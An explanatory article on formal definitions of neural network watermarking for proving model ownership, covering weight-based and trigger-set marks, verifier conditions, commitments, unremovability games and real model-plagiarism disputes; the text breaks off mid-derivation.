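# Formal definitions of neural network watermarking for proving ownership

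## What does a watermark in a neural network have to prove?

A neural network watermark is a secret pattern that a developer puts into a model, usually during training, so they can later show that a disputed model was derived from theirs. The idea comes from watermarking images, audio and video, where a hidden signal identifies the copyright holder. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017) applied it to trained networks in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, to their knowledge for the first time.

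A trained network is a file of numbers, called weights, with a description of how to combine them. Producing the file can take weeks of computing and a lot of data, but copying it takes minutes. Whoever gets hold of it can run it unchanged, fine-tune it (train it a little further on new data), or put it behind a web interface where outsiders send inputs and see only answers. A thief who doesn't have the file can use model extraction, which means sending many queries to the original network and training a new one on the replies.

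### The dispute and its parties

Suppose a company trains a model, embeds a mark in it, and later finds a competitor selling a model that behaves much like it. The company is the owner, and the competitor's model is the suspect model. A judge is any third party that rules on the ownership claim. The judge runs a verifier, an algorithm that takes a key and a model and outputs accept or reject. The claimant is whoever presents the key. This is usually the owner, but the judge cannot assume so.

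The competitor will probably answer that its model is independent, meaning that it was trained without access to the owner's. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes independent models as ones trained separately for the same task. Two networks trained to recognise the same ten kinds of object will agree on most photographs even if they were trained separately, so such agreement is poor evidence of copying.

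In some real disputes, the evidence of copying has been a mark that nobody planted. In June 2024 two members of the Stanford team behind the model Llama3-V apologised for plagiarising MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, built by Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest. According to TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024), Llama3-V could read ancient characters that the Chinese team had spent months scanning and annotating by hand. The team had never released that data, and the Tsinghua researcher Liu Zhiyuan said in SHINE's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model* that "even the error examples are the same". A model trained without access to MiniCPM would have had no obvious way to learn the skill, let alone make the same mistakes.

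A second case was less clear. In July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI reported an "extraordinary correlation" between Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. Huawei replied that it had developed its model independently, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The Decoder reported that the similarity lay mainly in the distribution of the attention parameters, the weights a language model uses to relate the words of a text to one another. A judge weighing that evidence would need to know how strongly two unrelated models of this kind correlate. In July 2026 a White House official made a similar accusation, that Moonshot AI had copied Anthropic's leading model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic's leading frontier model* (2026).

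Researchers call the Pangu type of evidence a fingerprint, meaning an identifying feature extracted from a finished model. Fingerprinting requires no change to training and does not reduce accuracy, but fingerprints can resemble each other by accident. *WGLE* (2025), a paper on networks that process graphs, notes that later processing can give independently trained models fingerprints like the protected model's. A watermark requires the owner to modify the model, but the owner can choose the pattern at random, which makes it possible to calculate how often chance alone would produce it.

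### Why a hash of the weights fails

The simplest proof of origin would be a hash, a short digest of a file that changes completely if any part of the file does. The owner would publish the hash of the weights, and the judge would hash the suspect's file and compare the two.

Comparing file hashes catches an exact copy and almost nothing else. Adi, Baum and colleagues reject this method in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018) because slight fine-tuning changes the weights while the model still classifies test examples correctly. A thief can also change the hash without training, by reordering the filters in a convolutional layer (the small pattern detectors in an image network) and reordering the following layer to match. Uchida and colleagues point out that this leaves the network's output unchanged. A watermark has to tolerate such changes, so the verifier must look for something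 that survives when individual weights are altered.

### A mark in the weights

The scheme of Uchida and colleagues hides a string of bits in one layer. They first average the layer's filters, which removes the dependence on their order and leaves a list of numbers $w$. The key is a secret matrix $X$ with one row for each bit. To read bit $j$, the verifier multiplies row $j$ by $w$, entry by entry, and adds up the results:

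$$b_j = 1 \text{ if } \sum_i X_{ji} w_i \ge 0, \text{ and } b_j = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

A toy layer has weights $w = (0.5, -0.2, 0.1)$, and the key has rows $(1, 1, -1)$, $(-1, 1, 2)$ and $(1, -2, 1)$. Each row gives a weighted sum of the weights, and a positive sum is read as 1 and a negative sum as 0. The sums are 0.2, −0.5 and 1.0, so the message is 101. An owner who wants the message 111 adds a penalty to the training objective that grows when a sum is negative. Training might then settle at $w = (0.4, 0, 0.3)$, where the sums are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 and the message is 111. If a thief's fine-tuning moves the weights to $(0.42, -0.01, 0.29)$, the hash of the weights changes, but the sums stay positive and the verifier still reads 111.

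In the real experiment, the message had 256 bits and the list $w$ had 576 entries. The network classified CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Its test error was 7.97% with the mark and 8.04% without, so the mark did not measurably reduce accuracy. The verifier still recovered every bit after fine-tuning. The mark has to be embedded while the network is learning its task. When the researchers adjusted the weights of a finished network without regard to the task, the setting that made all 256 bits readable raised the test error to 10.57%.

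A multi-bit watermark carries a message, while a zero-bit watermark is only present or absent. An owner can use a multi-bit watermark to give each customer a copy with a different message and later tell whose copy leaked.

### A mark in the behaviour

The other place for a mark is the network's behaviour. Adi and colleagues collected 100 abstract images and gave each one a label drawn at random from the task's classes, such as "automobile". These secret images and their assigned labels form the trigger set, and the marked model learns to reproduce the labels. During training, the researchers added two trigger images to each batch of ordinary photographs. Large networks have enough spare capacity to memorise these arbitrary labels. Attackers exploit the same capacity when they plant a backdoor, a hidden wrong response to chosen inputs.

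On CIFAR-10, the network marked from the start of training gave the assigned label on all 100 trigger images. An unmarked network did so on 7%, about the one in ten that random labels should give. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs was 93.81% with the mark and 93.42% without. On CIFAR-100, the unmarked network matched 1% of the trigger labels, about what random labels should give with a hundred classes.

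The two kinds of mark require different access to the suspect's model. To read the bit string, a judge needs white-box access, so the suspect must hand over the weights, either willingly or under compulsion. A trigger set needs only black-box access, which means sending inputs and reading outputs. The judge can do that through the suspect's public interface, and Liu and colleagues observe that the suspect need not know about the test. Marks are also described as static or dynamic. *Protecting Deep Neural Network Intellectual Property with Chaos-Based White-Box Watermarking* (2025) uses "static" for marks in a model's internal structure and "dynamic" for marks in its behaviour.

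Some black-box interfaces return a score for every class, while others return only the top label, and a scheme that works on one may fail on another. *Robust and Hard-to-Remove GNN Watermarking via Topological Invariant Perception* (Li and Shen, 2025) presents two versions of a watermark for graph networks. One reads the mark from an extra numerical output, so a thief can defeat the check by deleting that output, without affecting the model's accuracy. The other reads the mark from the ordinary class scores. Neither version has been shown to work when the interface returns only labels.

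### Marking a model and marking its output

An ownership dispute is about the model itself, whereas much public discussion of AI watermarks is about marks in the text or images that a model produces. A text generator can, for instance, favour certain words according to a secret rule, so that a detector with the key can later help to establish whether that system wrote a given passage. Adi and colleagues distinguish their work from an earlier scheme that marked a model's outputs. If the software that serves the model adds the output mark, a thief can avoid it by running the stolen weights with other software.

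*SoK*, a survey of watermarks for image classifiers (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), describes "active" schemes, in which the owner alters some of the deployed model's answers. A thief who trains a copy on those answers also trains the watermark into the copy. This protects only against thieves who copy the model through its interface, because the owner has to control the deployment to alter the answers.

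### Why one condition is not enough

An owner's first requirement, the acceptance condition, is that the verifier accept the marked model when given the true key. This condition is worthless on its own, because a verifier that accepts every model and key would satisfy it. Lukas and colleagues make the same point about robustness, the requirement that a mark survive alteration, noting that a procedure that always reports a zero-bit mark as present is perfectly robust.

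The rejection condition, that the verifier reject unrelated models and wrong keys, is also trivial to satisfy by itself. A verifier that always rejects makes no false accusations, but it never detects a stolen model. The verifier's output must depend on the model's origin only if both conditions are required. Liu and colleagues state them as two kinds of robustness. The judge should accept the claim if the suspect model is stolen, no matter what a dishonest suspect does, and reject it if the model is independent, no matter what a dishonest claimant does.

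Uchida and colleagues' early list of five requirements for a good watermark (fidelity, robustness, capacity, security and efficiency) doesn't include the requirement that an unmarked model fail the test. Their experiments show why this requirement is needed. They embedded a message of 256 ones, so a broken reader that printed 256 ones without looking at the weights would have scored perfectly on the marked network. The evidence against that possibility comes from the unmarked network, where the key read 53% of the bits wrongly, about what random guessing would give. The 7% in the trigger-set experiment is the same kind of evidence, since the always-accept verifier could also have produced the 100%. Four years later, Lukas and colleagues included the missing requirement and called it integrity, meaning that models trained without access to the source model do not retain the watermark.

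### Chance, keys and adversaries

No verifier is guaranteed to reject every unrelated model, because a model can match by chance. The unmarked toy layer above read 101, one bit away from the owner's 111. If the owner draws the entries of $X$ from a normal distribution centred on zero, each row is as likely to give a positive sum as a negative one, whatever the unrelated model's weights. A three-bit message then matches by chance for one key in eight, and a 256-bit message for one key in $2^{256}$.

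That probability is over keys, with the model fixed and the key drawn at random. A probability can also be over training runs. Training starts from random weights and usually takes the data in random order, so two runs give two different networks. Suppose an owner draws a very small trigger set, and the random labels happen to be the ones that almost any network would choose, say "ship" for a blue smear. Averaged over all possible keys, this is rare. But with this owner's key, nearly every unrelated network will pass, and testing the same network again will not reveal the error. A definition therefore has to state what is random. Adi and colleagues make both the key and the training run random, since their definitions include training a model and generating a key before the verifier runs.

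The false positive rate is the share of unrelated models that the verifier accepts. A judge cannot infer this rate from a high match on the marked model, as Li and Shen state explicitly. They ask the owner to test models that lack the owner's key and use the results to set the decision threshold, which is the share of matching labels or bits at which the verifier accepts.

Cryptographers usually state such guarantees differently, using a security parameter $n$ that corresponds roughly to the length of the key. A probability is negligible if it shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial in $n$. For example, $2^{-n}$ is negligible but $1/n^3$ is not. At $n = 100$, the first is below $10^{-30}$ and the second is one in a million. Because negligibility describes how a probability behaves as keys grow, it does not give the error rate a judge needs for a particular network with 100 trigger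 images.

These guarantees also hold only against efficient adversaries, meaning randomised algorithms that run in time polynomial in $n$. This restriction is hard to avoid because an adversary with unlimited computing power and unlimited correctly labelled data can train an accurate model from scratch, as Adi and colleagues note, and that model will carry no mark.

A dated commitment shows that the claimant's key existed by a certain date. Without it, a claimant could send 100 random pictures to the suspect model, record the answers, and present the list as a trigger set that matches perfectly. A commitment is a published value that fixes a secret without revealing it. Nobody can work out the secret from the value (the commitment is hiding), and the publisher cannot later pass off a different secret as the original (it is binding). The owner can hash the trigger set with a random string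 and post the result on a dated public record. Hashing failed for the weights because fine-tuning changes them, but it works here because the key is never fine-tuned. Liu and colleagues have the judge check that the claimant's commitment is valid and dated earlier than any commitment by the suspect. This stops a claimant from fitting the key to a suspect model that appeared after the commitment, but it does not stop them from choosing a misleading key in advance.

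## What are the parts of a watermarking scheme?

The acceptance and rejection conditions both refer to a key, a marked model and a verifier. Before a definition can assign probabilities to these conditions, it must specify the scheme's algorithms and each one's inputs and outputs. Cryptographers call this the syntax of a scheme. Researchers broadly agree that somebody makes a key, somebody embeds the mark and somebody checks for it later, but they divide the work differently. The division affects what a judge must see and whom the judge must trust.

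### Four descriptions

Adi and colleagues use three algorithms. KeyGen outputs a secret marking key mk and a verification key vk, which the owner can publish. Mark takes a model and mk and outputs a marked model. Verify takes both keys and a model and outputs 1 or 0. It needs both keys because, in their construction, mk contains the trigger set and vk contains commitments to it. The judge tests the suspect model with mk and uses vk to confirm that the claimant has not swapped the trigger set. Because the judge learns mk, the scheme is only "privately verifiable", meaning that it requires an honest judge who doesn't leak the keys.

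Lukas and colleagues have an Embed procedure, which takes a key $T$, a message $m$ and a model, and an Extract procedure, which takes the key and a model and returns whatever message it finds. The judge then compares the two messages. For messages $a$ and $b$ of $N$ bits, the success rate is the share of positions where they agree:

$$\Delta(a,b) = \frac{\text{number of positions } i \text{ with } a_i = b_i}{N}.$$

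The judge accepts if this share is at least the decision threshold $\theta$.

In a third version, from *Regulating Ownership Verification for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Wang and Liew, 2021), the Gen algorithm makes a key, and the Embed algorithm returns the marked model and a verifier made for it. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) uses a single secret key, sk. It defines watermarks for any list of real numbers $x$ and then applies the definition to part of a language model's weights.

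| Description | Making the key | Embedding the mark | Checking for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adi and colleagues | KeyGen() → (mk, vk) | Mark(M, mk) → marked model | Verify(mk, vk, M) → 0 or 1 |
| Lukas and colleagues | No algorithm; T is given | Embed(T, m, M) → marked model | Extract(T, M) → message, then compare with m at threshold θ |
| Li and colleagues | Gen(1^N) → key | Embed(M, key) → (marked model, verify) | verify(M, key) → 0 or 1 |
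| Christ and colleagues | Setup(1^λ) → sk | Watermark(sk, x) → x′ | Detect(sk, x′) → true or false |

By cryptographic convention, the inputs $1^N$ and $1^\lambda$ pass the security parameter to an algorithm. KeyGen also receives this parameter, but Adi and colleagues omit it from their notation.

### Keys made from the model

KeyGen, Gen and Setup do not take a model as input, so the owner could run them before training anything. Lukas and colleagues do not define a key-generation algorithm. They take the key as given, so the owner may have built it from the trained model. This suits their survey of eleven schemes, some of which build the key that way.

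One such scheme is frontier stitching, which uses adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. As Adi and colleagues describe it, the owner generates some altered inputs that the model gets wrong and some that it still gets right, then fine-tunes the model until it classifies them all correctly. These inputs and their correct labels are the key. An unrelated model that never had the original model's weaknesses would also classify them correctly, and the verifier would accept it. The test therefore depends on unrelated models misclassifying the same inputs, and Adi and colleagues object that nobody knows under what conditions adversarial examples carry over from one model to another. The earlier calculation of chance matches does not apply here because it assumed a random key, while this owner computes the key from a model trained for the same task.

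Adi and colleagues allow the embedding algorithm, Mark(M, mk), to ignore the model M, except as a guide to the accuracy it should reach, and train a new marked network from scratch, although the notation suggests that it modifies a finished network. The algorithm also needs access to correct labels for ordinary inputs, which the notation omits. Uchida and colleagues describe how an outside party, such as a model-sharing platform, can embed a mark on the owner's behalf without labelled data, by fine-tuning the network with its own predictions as labels.

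### Reading a message or checking a claim

Three of the four descriptions end in a yes or no. In the fourth, by Lukas and colleagues, the owner chooses a message and the extractor reads it back. For zero-bit marks, they treat the message as a string of ones, and the extractor outputs a 1 wherever it detects the mark. If a suspect model matches eight of ten trigger labels, the extracted string has eight ones and the success rate is 0.8. A judge with $\theta = 0.75$ would accept this, but one with $\theta = 0.9$ would reject it. The verifier of Adi and colleagues has a similar threshold, since it tolerates a small share of wrong labels, but the threshold is built into Verify instead of being an input.

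The same scheme can fall into different classes under the two forms. Lukas and colleagues list the trigger-set scheme as multi-bit, although its own Verify outputs a single bit. Both classifications are defensible, because the owner chooses the trigger labels and could use them to encode a message.

The difference matters to an owner who has sold 1,000 individually marked copies and finds one on the internet. The owner can read the message once with an extractor and a shared key, then look up the customer. If the scheme has only a yes-or-no verifier and a separate key for each customer, the owner has to run the verifier up to 1,000 times, and each run could match by chance.

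### Who supplies the verifier

In the other three descriptions, the checking algorithm is public and the same for everybody, but Li and colleagues give each marked model its own verifier, which the owner keeps as evidence. To claim ownership, the owner gives the key, the verifier and access to the suspect model to the judge, whom Li and colleagues call a "notary".

Under this arrangement, a dishonest claimant could again submit a verifier that accepts everything, such as a program that prints 1 whatever the model and key. Li and colleagues propose a protocol without a central judge, in which the owner signs and broadcasts a time-stamped message containing hashes of the key and the verifier. The message proves that the verifier existed on that date, but a program that always accepts can have an old date too. The judge would still have to inspect the verifier's code, or run it with wrong keys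 and on unrelated models, whereas a public algorithm needs checking only once.

### When the judge needs the original

In the definition by Christ and colleagues, Detect takes only the secret key and the suspect content. Their detector for weights also needs the original unmarked content.

The scheme marks the biases in a language model's last layer. There is one bias for each token (a word or piece of a word), and raising it makes the model more likely to produce that token. Setup draws a random list $\Delta$ from a normal distribution centred on zero, with one small entry per token, and Watermark adds it to the original biases $x$. Given a suspect's biases $c$, the detector subtracts the original and measures how well the remainder lines up with the key:

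$$\text{score} = \sum_i (c_i - x_i)\,\Delta_i.$$

It accepts if the score is high enough and $c$ is also close to the marked list $x + \Delta$.

A toy model with three tokens shows why the subtraction helps. Let $x = (2.0, -1.0, 0.5)$ and $\Delta = (0.1, -0.2, 0.1)$, so that the marked biases are $(2.1, -1.2, 0.6)$. With the subtraction, the marked model scores 0.06 and the unmarked model scores 0. Without it, they would score 0.51 and 0.45, because the original biases, which are unrelated to the mark, would add 0.45 to each score.

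The extra input also makes fraud possible. A dishonest claimant could invent any $\Delta$, subtract it from the suspect's biases, and present the result as the "original". Subtracting this false original from the suspect's biases would give exactly $\Delta$, so the detector would accept a model that the claimant had no part in making. The owner therefore has to commit to the original as well as to the key.

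Christ and colleagues give a second detector that lets a judge check for the mark in the weights without seeing either the weights or the original model. It adds up the entries of $\Delta$ for the distinct tokens in text produced by the suspect model. They prove that this total approximates the score from the weights when the text is varied enough, and about 300 tokens sufficed in their experiments.

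### One scheme, two descriptions

The bit-string scheme of Uchida and colleagues shows how much can depend on where a definition draws the line between key and verifier. Its secret matrix $X$ reads the bits from $w$, the list of averaged filter weights. To embed bits $b_j$, the owner trains the network on the usual error $E_0$ plus a penalty:

$$E(w) = E_0(w) - \lambda \sum_j \big[\, b_j \log y_j + (1-b_j)\log(1-y_j)\,\big], \qquad y_j = \sigma\Big(\sum_i X_{ji} w_i\Big).$$

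The function $\sigma$ turns any sum into a number between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$, set to 0.01, controls the strength of the penalty. If the owner wants a 1 in position $j$, the penalty for that bit is close to zero when the sum is large and positive. The matrix stays fixed while training adjusts the weights.

The researchers tried three kinds of matrix. With a single 1 in each row, each bit depends on the sign of one averaged weight, and the test error was 8.21%. With a 1 and a −1 in each row, each bit depends on the difference between two averaged weights, and the error was 8.37%. With random normal entries, each bit depends on all the averaged weights, and the error was 7.97%, the figure given earlier. The random matrix also made the bits much easier to embed, with a final penalty of about 0.0005, compared with 0.12 for the single weights and 0.06 for the differences.

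In the terms of Lukas and colleagues, the key $T$ is the matrix $X$ and the message $m$ is the bit string. Li and colleagues' definition has no separate message, so they must decide which parts of the scheme belong to the key and which to the verifier. In the simplified account they use, the owner replaces some of the model's weights with special numbers. The key might be the numbers alone, with their positions stored in the verifier, or it might be both the numbers and the positions, which leaves the verifier as a simple comparison that anyone could write.

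Li and colleagues then ask whether the scheme is "key-privacy-preserving", meaning that no efficient adversary given the clean model, the marked model and two candidate keys can tell which key the owner embedded significantly better than by guessing at random. They conclude that it is when the positions belong to the verifier, but not when they belong to the key.

The same split occurs with the random matrix. In the first case, the key includes both the matrix and the message, so the adversary can run the extraction with each candidate key. In the toy layer from before, the marked weights are $(0.4, 0, 0.3)$, and two candidate keys both carry the message 111. The true matrix, with rows $(1, 1, -1)$, $(-1, 1, 2)$ and $(1, -2, 1)$, gives 111. The wrong one, with rows $(-1, 1, 1)$, $(1, 0, -2)$ and $(0, 1, 1)$, gives 001, so the adversary rejects it.

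Now suppose that the key is only the message and the verifier keeps the matrix hidden. The adversary must decide whether the message is, for example, 111 or 010. If the signs in the first and third rows of the matrix are reversed, weights that decoded to 111 decode to 010. A matrix drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero is equally likely to have the original rows or the reversed ones. The penalty is also the same in both cases, because pushing the weights towards a 1 with some row is the same as pushing them towards a 0 with the reversed row. The marked weights therefore have the same distribution whatever the message, and even an adversary with unlimited computing power can do no better than guess.

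This argument depends on the random matrix. If an owner instead overwrote a few weights with numbers from the key, the adversary could compare the marked file with the clean one, find the changed weights and read off the numbers, even if the positions were stored in the verifier. The conclusion of Li and colleagues is therefore right for the scheme with random rows, but it does not follow from their simplified account.

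### From programs to networks

These descriptions come from cryptographic work on watermarking computer programs. Adi and colleagues name two inspirations for their terminology and definitions. One is Kim and Wu's *Watermarking Cryptographic Functionalities from Standard Lattice Assumptions*. The other is a study of obfuscation that first appeared in 2001, to which Kim and Wu trace the mathematical foundations of watermarking. Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it still runs but nobody can work out how.

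The obfuscation study defines a keyed pair of algorithms, Mark and Extract. Mark puts a message into a program, and Extract returns either the message or a symbol meaning "unmarked". The marked program must compute exactly the same function as the original. The definition also requires meaningfulness, which means that most programs should count as unmarked. Formally, for any fixed program and a randomly drawn key, the probability that Extract finds a message must be negligible. Meaningfulness is an early form of the rejection condition.

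Requiring a marked program to compute exactly the same function as the original proved too strong, because such a watermark can be removed if indistinguishability obfuscators exist. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites programs so that, if two programs have the same size and compute the same function, nobody can tell their rewritten versions apart. Suppose a thief runs a marked program through an obfuscator and the mark survives. Extract would then find a mark in the rewritten marked program but, for almost every key, not in the rewritten original. Extract could therefore be used to tell the two rewritten programs apart, which the obfuscator's definition rules out, so the mark cannot reliably survive.

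Later work avoids this result by letting the marked program give different answers on a negligible fraction of inputs. Kim and Wu mark pseudorandom functions, which are keyed functions whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. Their Setup algorithm outputs a watermarking key. Mark takes that key, a function key and a message, and outputs a marked program. Extract takes the watermarking key and a program, and returns a message or "unmarked". In the basic design, which they credit to Cohen and colleagues, Mark evaluates the function at several secret inputs, uses the results to compute one special input, and changes the answer there. Anyone who knows the secret inputs can recompute the special input and check the answer. Planting an answer at a hidden input closely resembles using a trigger set.

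Neural networks needed a looser definition of preserving the function than programs did. Kim and Wu require the marked and original programs to agree on almost every input, while Adi and colleagues require only that the marked and original models be about equally accurate. Two classifiers that each label 93% of photographs correctly would meet that requirement even if they made their mistakes on different photographs and so disagreed on 14% of the total.

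A more serious difference is that Kim and Wu's functions are impossible to learn from examples. They chose such functions because Cohen and colleagues showed that nobody can watermark an efficiently learnable class of functions. An attacker could query the marked program, learn the function and write a new program without the mark. Neural networks do tasks that a machine has already learned from examples, so a definition for networks has to limit the attacker in some other way. Adi and colleagues limit the attacker's computing time, and Christ and colleagues limit what the attacker knows about the original model.

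*Composability in Watermarking Schemes* (2024) counts any program that can do the protected job as a copy, however different its code or individual answers, so the definition doesn't compare the attacker's program with an original. Cryptographers usually define security by a game that an adversary should be unable to win, such as decrypting a message without the key. Here, the attacker receives a marked secret key and writes any program they like. The program is "good" if it wins the game with more than negligible advantage, and a tracing algorithm must be able to extract the mark from every good program.

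### Schemes with no embedding algorithm

*DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) describes an active scheme, which leaves the owner's model unmarked. Software in front of the model changes the answers to a small share of queries, for example under 0.5%. For every query, the software computes a 256-bit hash with a secret key. If the first 128 bits, read as a number, fall below a set limit, the client gets a wrong answer, and the other 128 bits determine which one. The choice looks random from outside, but the same query always gets the same answer. At a rate of 0.5%, a client who sends 50,000 queries gets about 250 wrong answers, which form that client's trigger set together with their queries. The owner registers a commitment to this set, linked to the client's account, so a match also identifies who copied the model.

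The owner never runs anything corresponding to Mark or Embed, because the thief embeds the mark by training on the altered answers. The acceptance condition must therefore be a claim about how thieves train their models, rather than about the output of the owner's embedding algorithm, and the support for that claim is experimental. Szyller and colleagues trained networks on data with 250 wrong labels. With ordinary training, most of the networks reproduced the wrong labels at least as reliably as they classified test images. Some small networks for handwritten digits failed to learn the mark, but they also scored about 10% on the digits themselves, no better than guessing among ten classes. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, weakened the mark in some other small networks.

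The judge in this scheme also needs the owner's original model, to check that the model's answers to the trigger inputs differ from the registered answers. Without this check, a claimant could register ordinary photographs with correct labels, and any accurate model would match.

Fingerprinting has no embedding step. In the notation above, one algorithm takes a finished model and outputs a key, and another takes the key and a suspect model and outputs 1 or 0. Frontier stitching would be a fingerprint if the owner left out the fine-tuning and only recorded how the model answered the altered inputs. The term can be confusing because DeepMarks calls itself a fingerprinting framework but writes a message into the weights, and Lukas and colleagues class it as a watermark. A fingerprint has no random pattern from which to calculate the chance of a false match, so the owner has to collect unrelated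 models and count how many match.

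## When must the verifier accept, and does that include altered copies?

An owner can check the acceptance condition by running the verifier on the marked model before sharing it. Researchers define three versions of this condition, and a careful owner can meet even the strictest. It is much harder to guarantee that the verifier will also accept copies a thief has altered.

### From certainty to "much greater than one half"

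Adi and colleagues call the condition correctness and require certainty. Their procedure MModel trains a model $M$, generates the keys mk and vk, and embeds the mark to produce $\hat M$. Correctness means that

$$\Pr_{(M,\hat M,\mathrm{mk},\mathrm{vk})\leftarrow \mathrm{MModel}()}\big[\mathrm{Verify}(\mathrm{mk},\mathrm{vk},\hat M)=1\big]=1.$$

The probability is taken over the training run, the embedding and the choice of key, so a value of exactly 1 rules out failures caused by an unlucky key or a bad training run.

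Li and colleagues allow rare failures, requiring the verifier to accept with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is negligible in the security parameter. They do not specify what this probability is taken over. Key generation and embedding are presumably random, but the clean model could be random or fixed. If it is fixed, the condition has to hold for every clean model, including any that are unusually hard to mark. If it is random, the probability is averaged over training runs, so the condition could hold even if the verifier fails on those models.

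The weakest version comes from *TATTOOED* (Pagnotta, Hitaj and colleagues, 2022), a scheme that marks the weights. It requires only that the probability of acceptance be "≫ 1/2". That symbol has no fixed value, so a scheme that failed on one marked model in ten might qualify. It is also unclear where the probability comes from, because Pagnotta and colleagues define Mark and Verify as deterministic, so for a given key, message and model, the verifier either always accepts or always rejects. A judge therefore could not correct a mistake by running the verifier repeatedly and taking the majority answer, as they could with a randomised verifier that was right 60% of the time.

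The scheme's arithmetic suggests that the randomness lies in the key. The key generates a random pattern $c_i$ of +1s and −1s for each message bit $b_i$, with one entry for each of $R$ weights. The owner writes the bits as +1 or −1 too, multiplies each pattern by its bit, and adds a small multiple $\gamma$ of the total to the weights. To read bit $i$, the verifier subtracts the stored original weights, multiplies the remainder by $c_i$ entry by entry, and adds up the results. For a message of $P$ bits, this gives

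$$y_i=\gamma\Big(R\,b_i+\sum_{j\neq i} b_j\,(c_i\cdot c_j)\Big).$$

The verifier reads each bit from the sign of $y_i$. The first term is the signal, and the second is interference from other patterns that overlap with $c_i$, typically about $\sqrt{R(P-1)}$ in size. With 100 weights and 26 bits, the signal is 100 and the interference about 50, so the verifier misreads about 2% of the bits. With 10,000 weights, the signal is 10,000 and the interference about 500, so it makes almost no errors. The full scheme adds an error-correcting code, and its verifier accepts if at least 90% of the bits match. On an unaltered model of realistic size, it therefore accepts with a probability much closer to 1 than the definition requires.

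### How an embedder can guarantee acceptance

Although training can fail, a definition can require that the verifier always accept a newly marked model, because the embedding algorithm can test its own output. In the scheme of Adi and colleagues, mk contains the trigger set and the random strings used in the commitments, which is enough to recompute vk. Mark can therefore run Verify on the model it has just trained and try again if Verify rejects it.

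Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9, independently of the others. If Mark stops after $n$ attempts, it fails with probability $0.1^n$ (one in ten billion for $n = 10$), which is negligible, so the scheme meets Li and colleagues' condition. If Mark continues until it succeeds, the verifier accepts with probability 1, but Mark's running time has no fixed limit. Adi and colleagues avoid this complication by assuming a backdooring algorithm whose output gets at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the trigger labels wrong. Their verifier tolerates the same share, so it always accepts.

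A cruder embedder could attach a list of the trigger images and their labels to the model file, with an instruction to check the list before running the network. The verifier would always accept this model unless a thief deleted the list.

### The marked model must still work

Acceptance is also easy to achieve if the marked model is allowed to be useless. A network that had learned 100 trigger labels and nothing else would pass. Adi and colleagues therefore require a scheme to be functionality-preserving, which means that for any output of MModel

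$$\Pr_x[M(x)=f(x)]\approx\Pr_x[\hat M(x)=f(x)],$$

where $f(x)$ is the correct label and $x$ ranges over the inputs that have one. They put no number on "≈". Pagnotta and colleagues use almost the same formula, but their $x$ ranges over the dataset on which the owner trained the model. A network that had memorised its training data would satisfy this version even if the embedding had ruined its performance on new inputs.

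Separate test data solve that problem, but average accuracy can still mislead. Lukas and colleagues found that embedding a watermark lowered test accuracy by about one percentage point for most schemes, and that a model may forget an entire class while it learns certain marks. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, forgetting one class lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.1%, so they recommend checking the accuracy of each class.

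### The unremovability game

Adi and colleagues define unremovability by a game with three steps:

1. MModel produces $M$, $\hat M$, mk and vk.
2. The adversary receives the marked model $\hat M$, the verification key vk and a source of correct labels, and outputs a model $\tilde M$.
3. The adversary wins if $\tilde M$ is about as accurate as the unmarked $M$ and $\mathrm{Verify}(\mathrm{mk},\mathrm{vk},\tilde M)=0$.

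A scheme is unremovable if every efficient adversary has only a negligible chance of winning. Only mk is secret from the adversary, who knows the algorithms and can see all the weights.

Read literally, this definition is impossible to satisfy. The adversary here can train a new model from scratch, just as one with unlimited resources can, because the owner's training algorithm is efficient and needs only correct labels. If the scheme meets the rejection condition, the verifier will reject the new model and the adversary will win.

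Adi and colleagues supply the missing limit in a separate property of backdoors, which they call persistency. Suppose an algorithm removes the backdoor from a marked model in time $t$ and leaves the model accurate. Persistency requires that the same algorithm, given any other starting model, also produce an accurate model in time $t$. If training takes 100 hours and removal takes ten, the algorithm would have to turn a network with random weights into an accurate one in ten hours. This contradicts the 100-hour training time, so no such algorithm exists. Persistency therefore means that removing a mark is as much work as training a model. It is an assumption about backdoors, and whether real ones satisfy it has to be tested by experiment.

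### Other definitions for altered copies

Li and colleagues extend their acceptance condition directly. If $M_{\text{tuned}}$ is a copy that a thief has fine-tuned, pruned (by deleting some of its neurons) or distilled (by training another model to imitate it), then

$$\Pr[\mathrm{verify}(M_{\text{tuned}},\mathrm{key})=1]\geq 1-\epsilon.$$

The same bound applies after overwriting, in which the thief embeds a second mark with their own key. The owner's mark must survive, but both marks may then pass verification, so the judge needs dated evidence to decide which came first.

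The formula has no accuracy requirement, so the verifier would have to accept a stolen model even if the thief had pruned every neuron. Li and colleagues include such a requirement in another experiment, where the adversary also sees the key. To win, the adversary must make the verifier reject the altered model without reducing the model's performance by more than a set amount $\delta$.

Pagnotta and colleagues require the verifier to give the same answer for the marked model and for any altered copy that is about as accurate. A scheme whose embedding had failed would meet this requirement, since the verifier would reject both models. Lukas and colleagues likewise compare the message in the altered copy with the message in the marked model, rather than with the message the owner intended. Both formulas therefore also need the acceptance condition.

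Lukas and colleagues combine the requirements in a game where the defender must tell an attacked copy from an unmarked model. The game starts with two trained models, $M$ and $M_0$. The defender marks $M$, and the attacker turns the marked model into $M_1$. The defender then receives either $M_0$ or $M_1$, each with probability one half, and runs the verifier. The attacker wins if the verifier gives the right answer with probability at most $0.5+\varepsilon$.

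Let $a$ be the probability that the verifier accepts the attacked copy, and $r$ the probability that it accepts the unmarked model. The verifier is right with probability

$$\tfrac12\,a+\tfrac12\,(1-r)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,(a-r),$$

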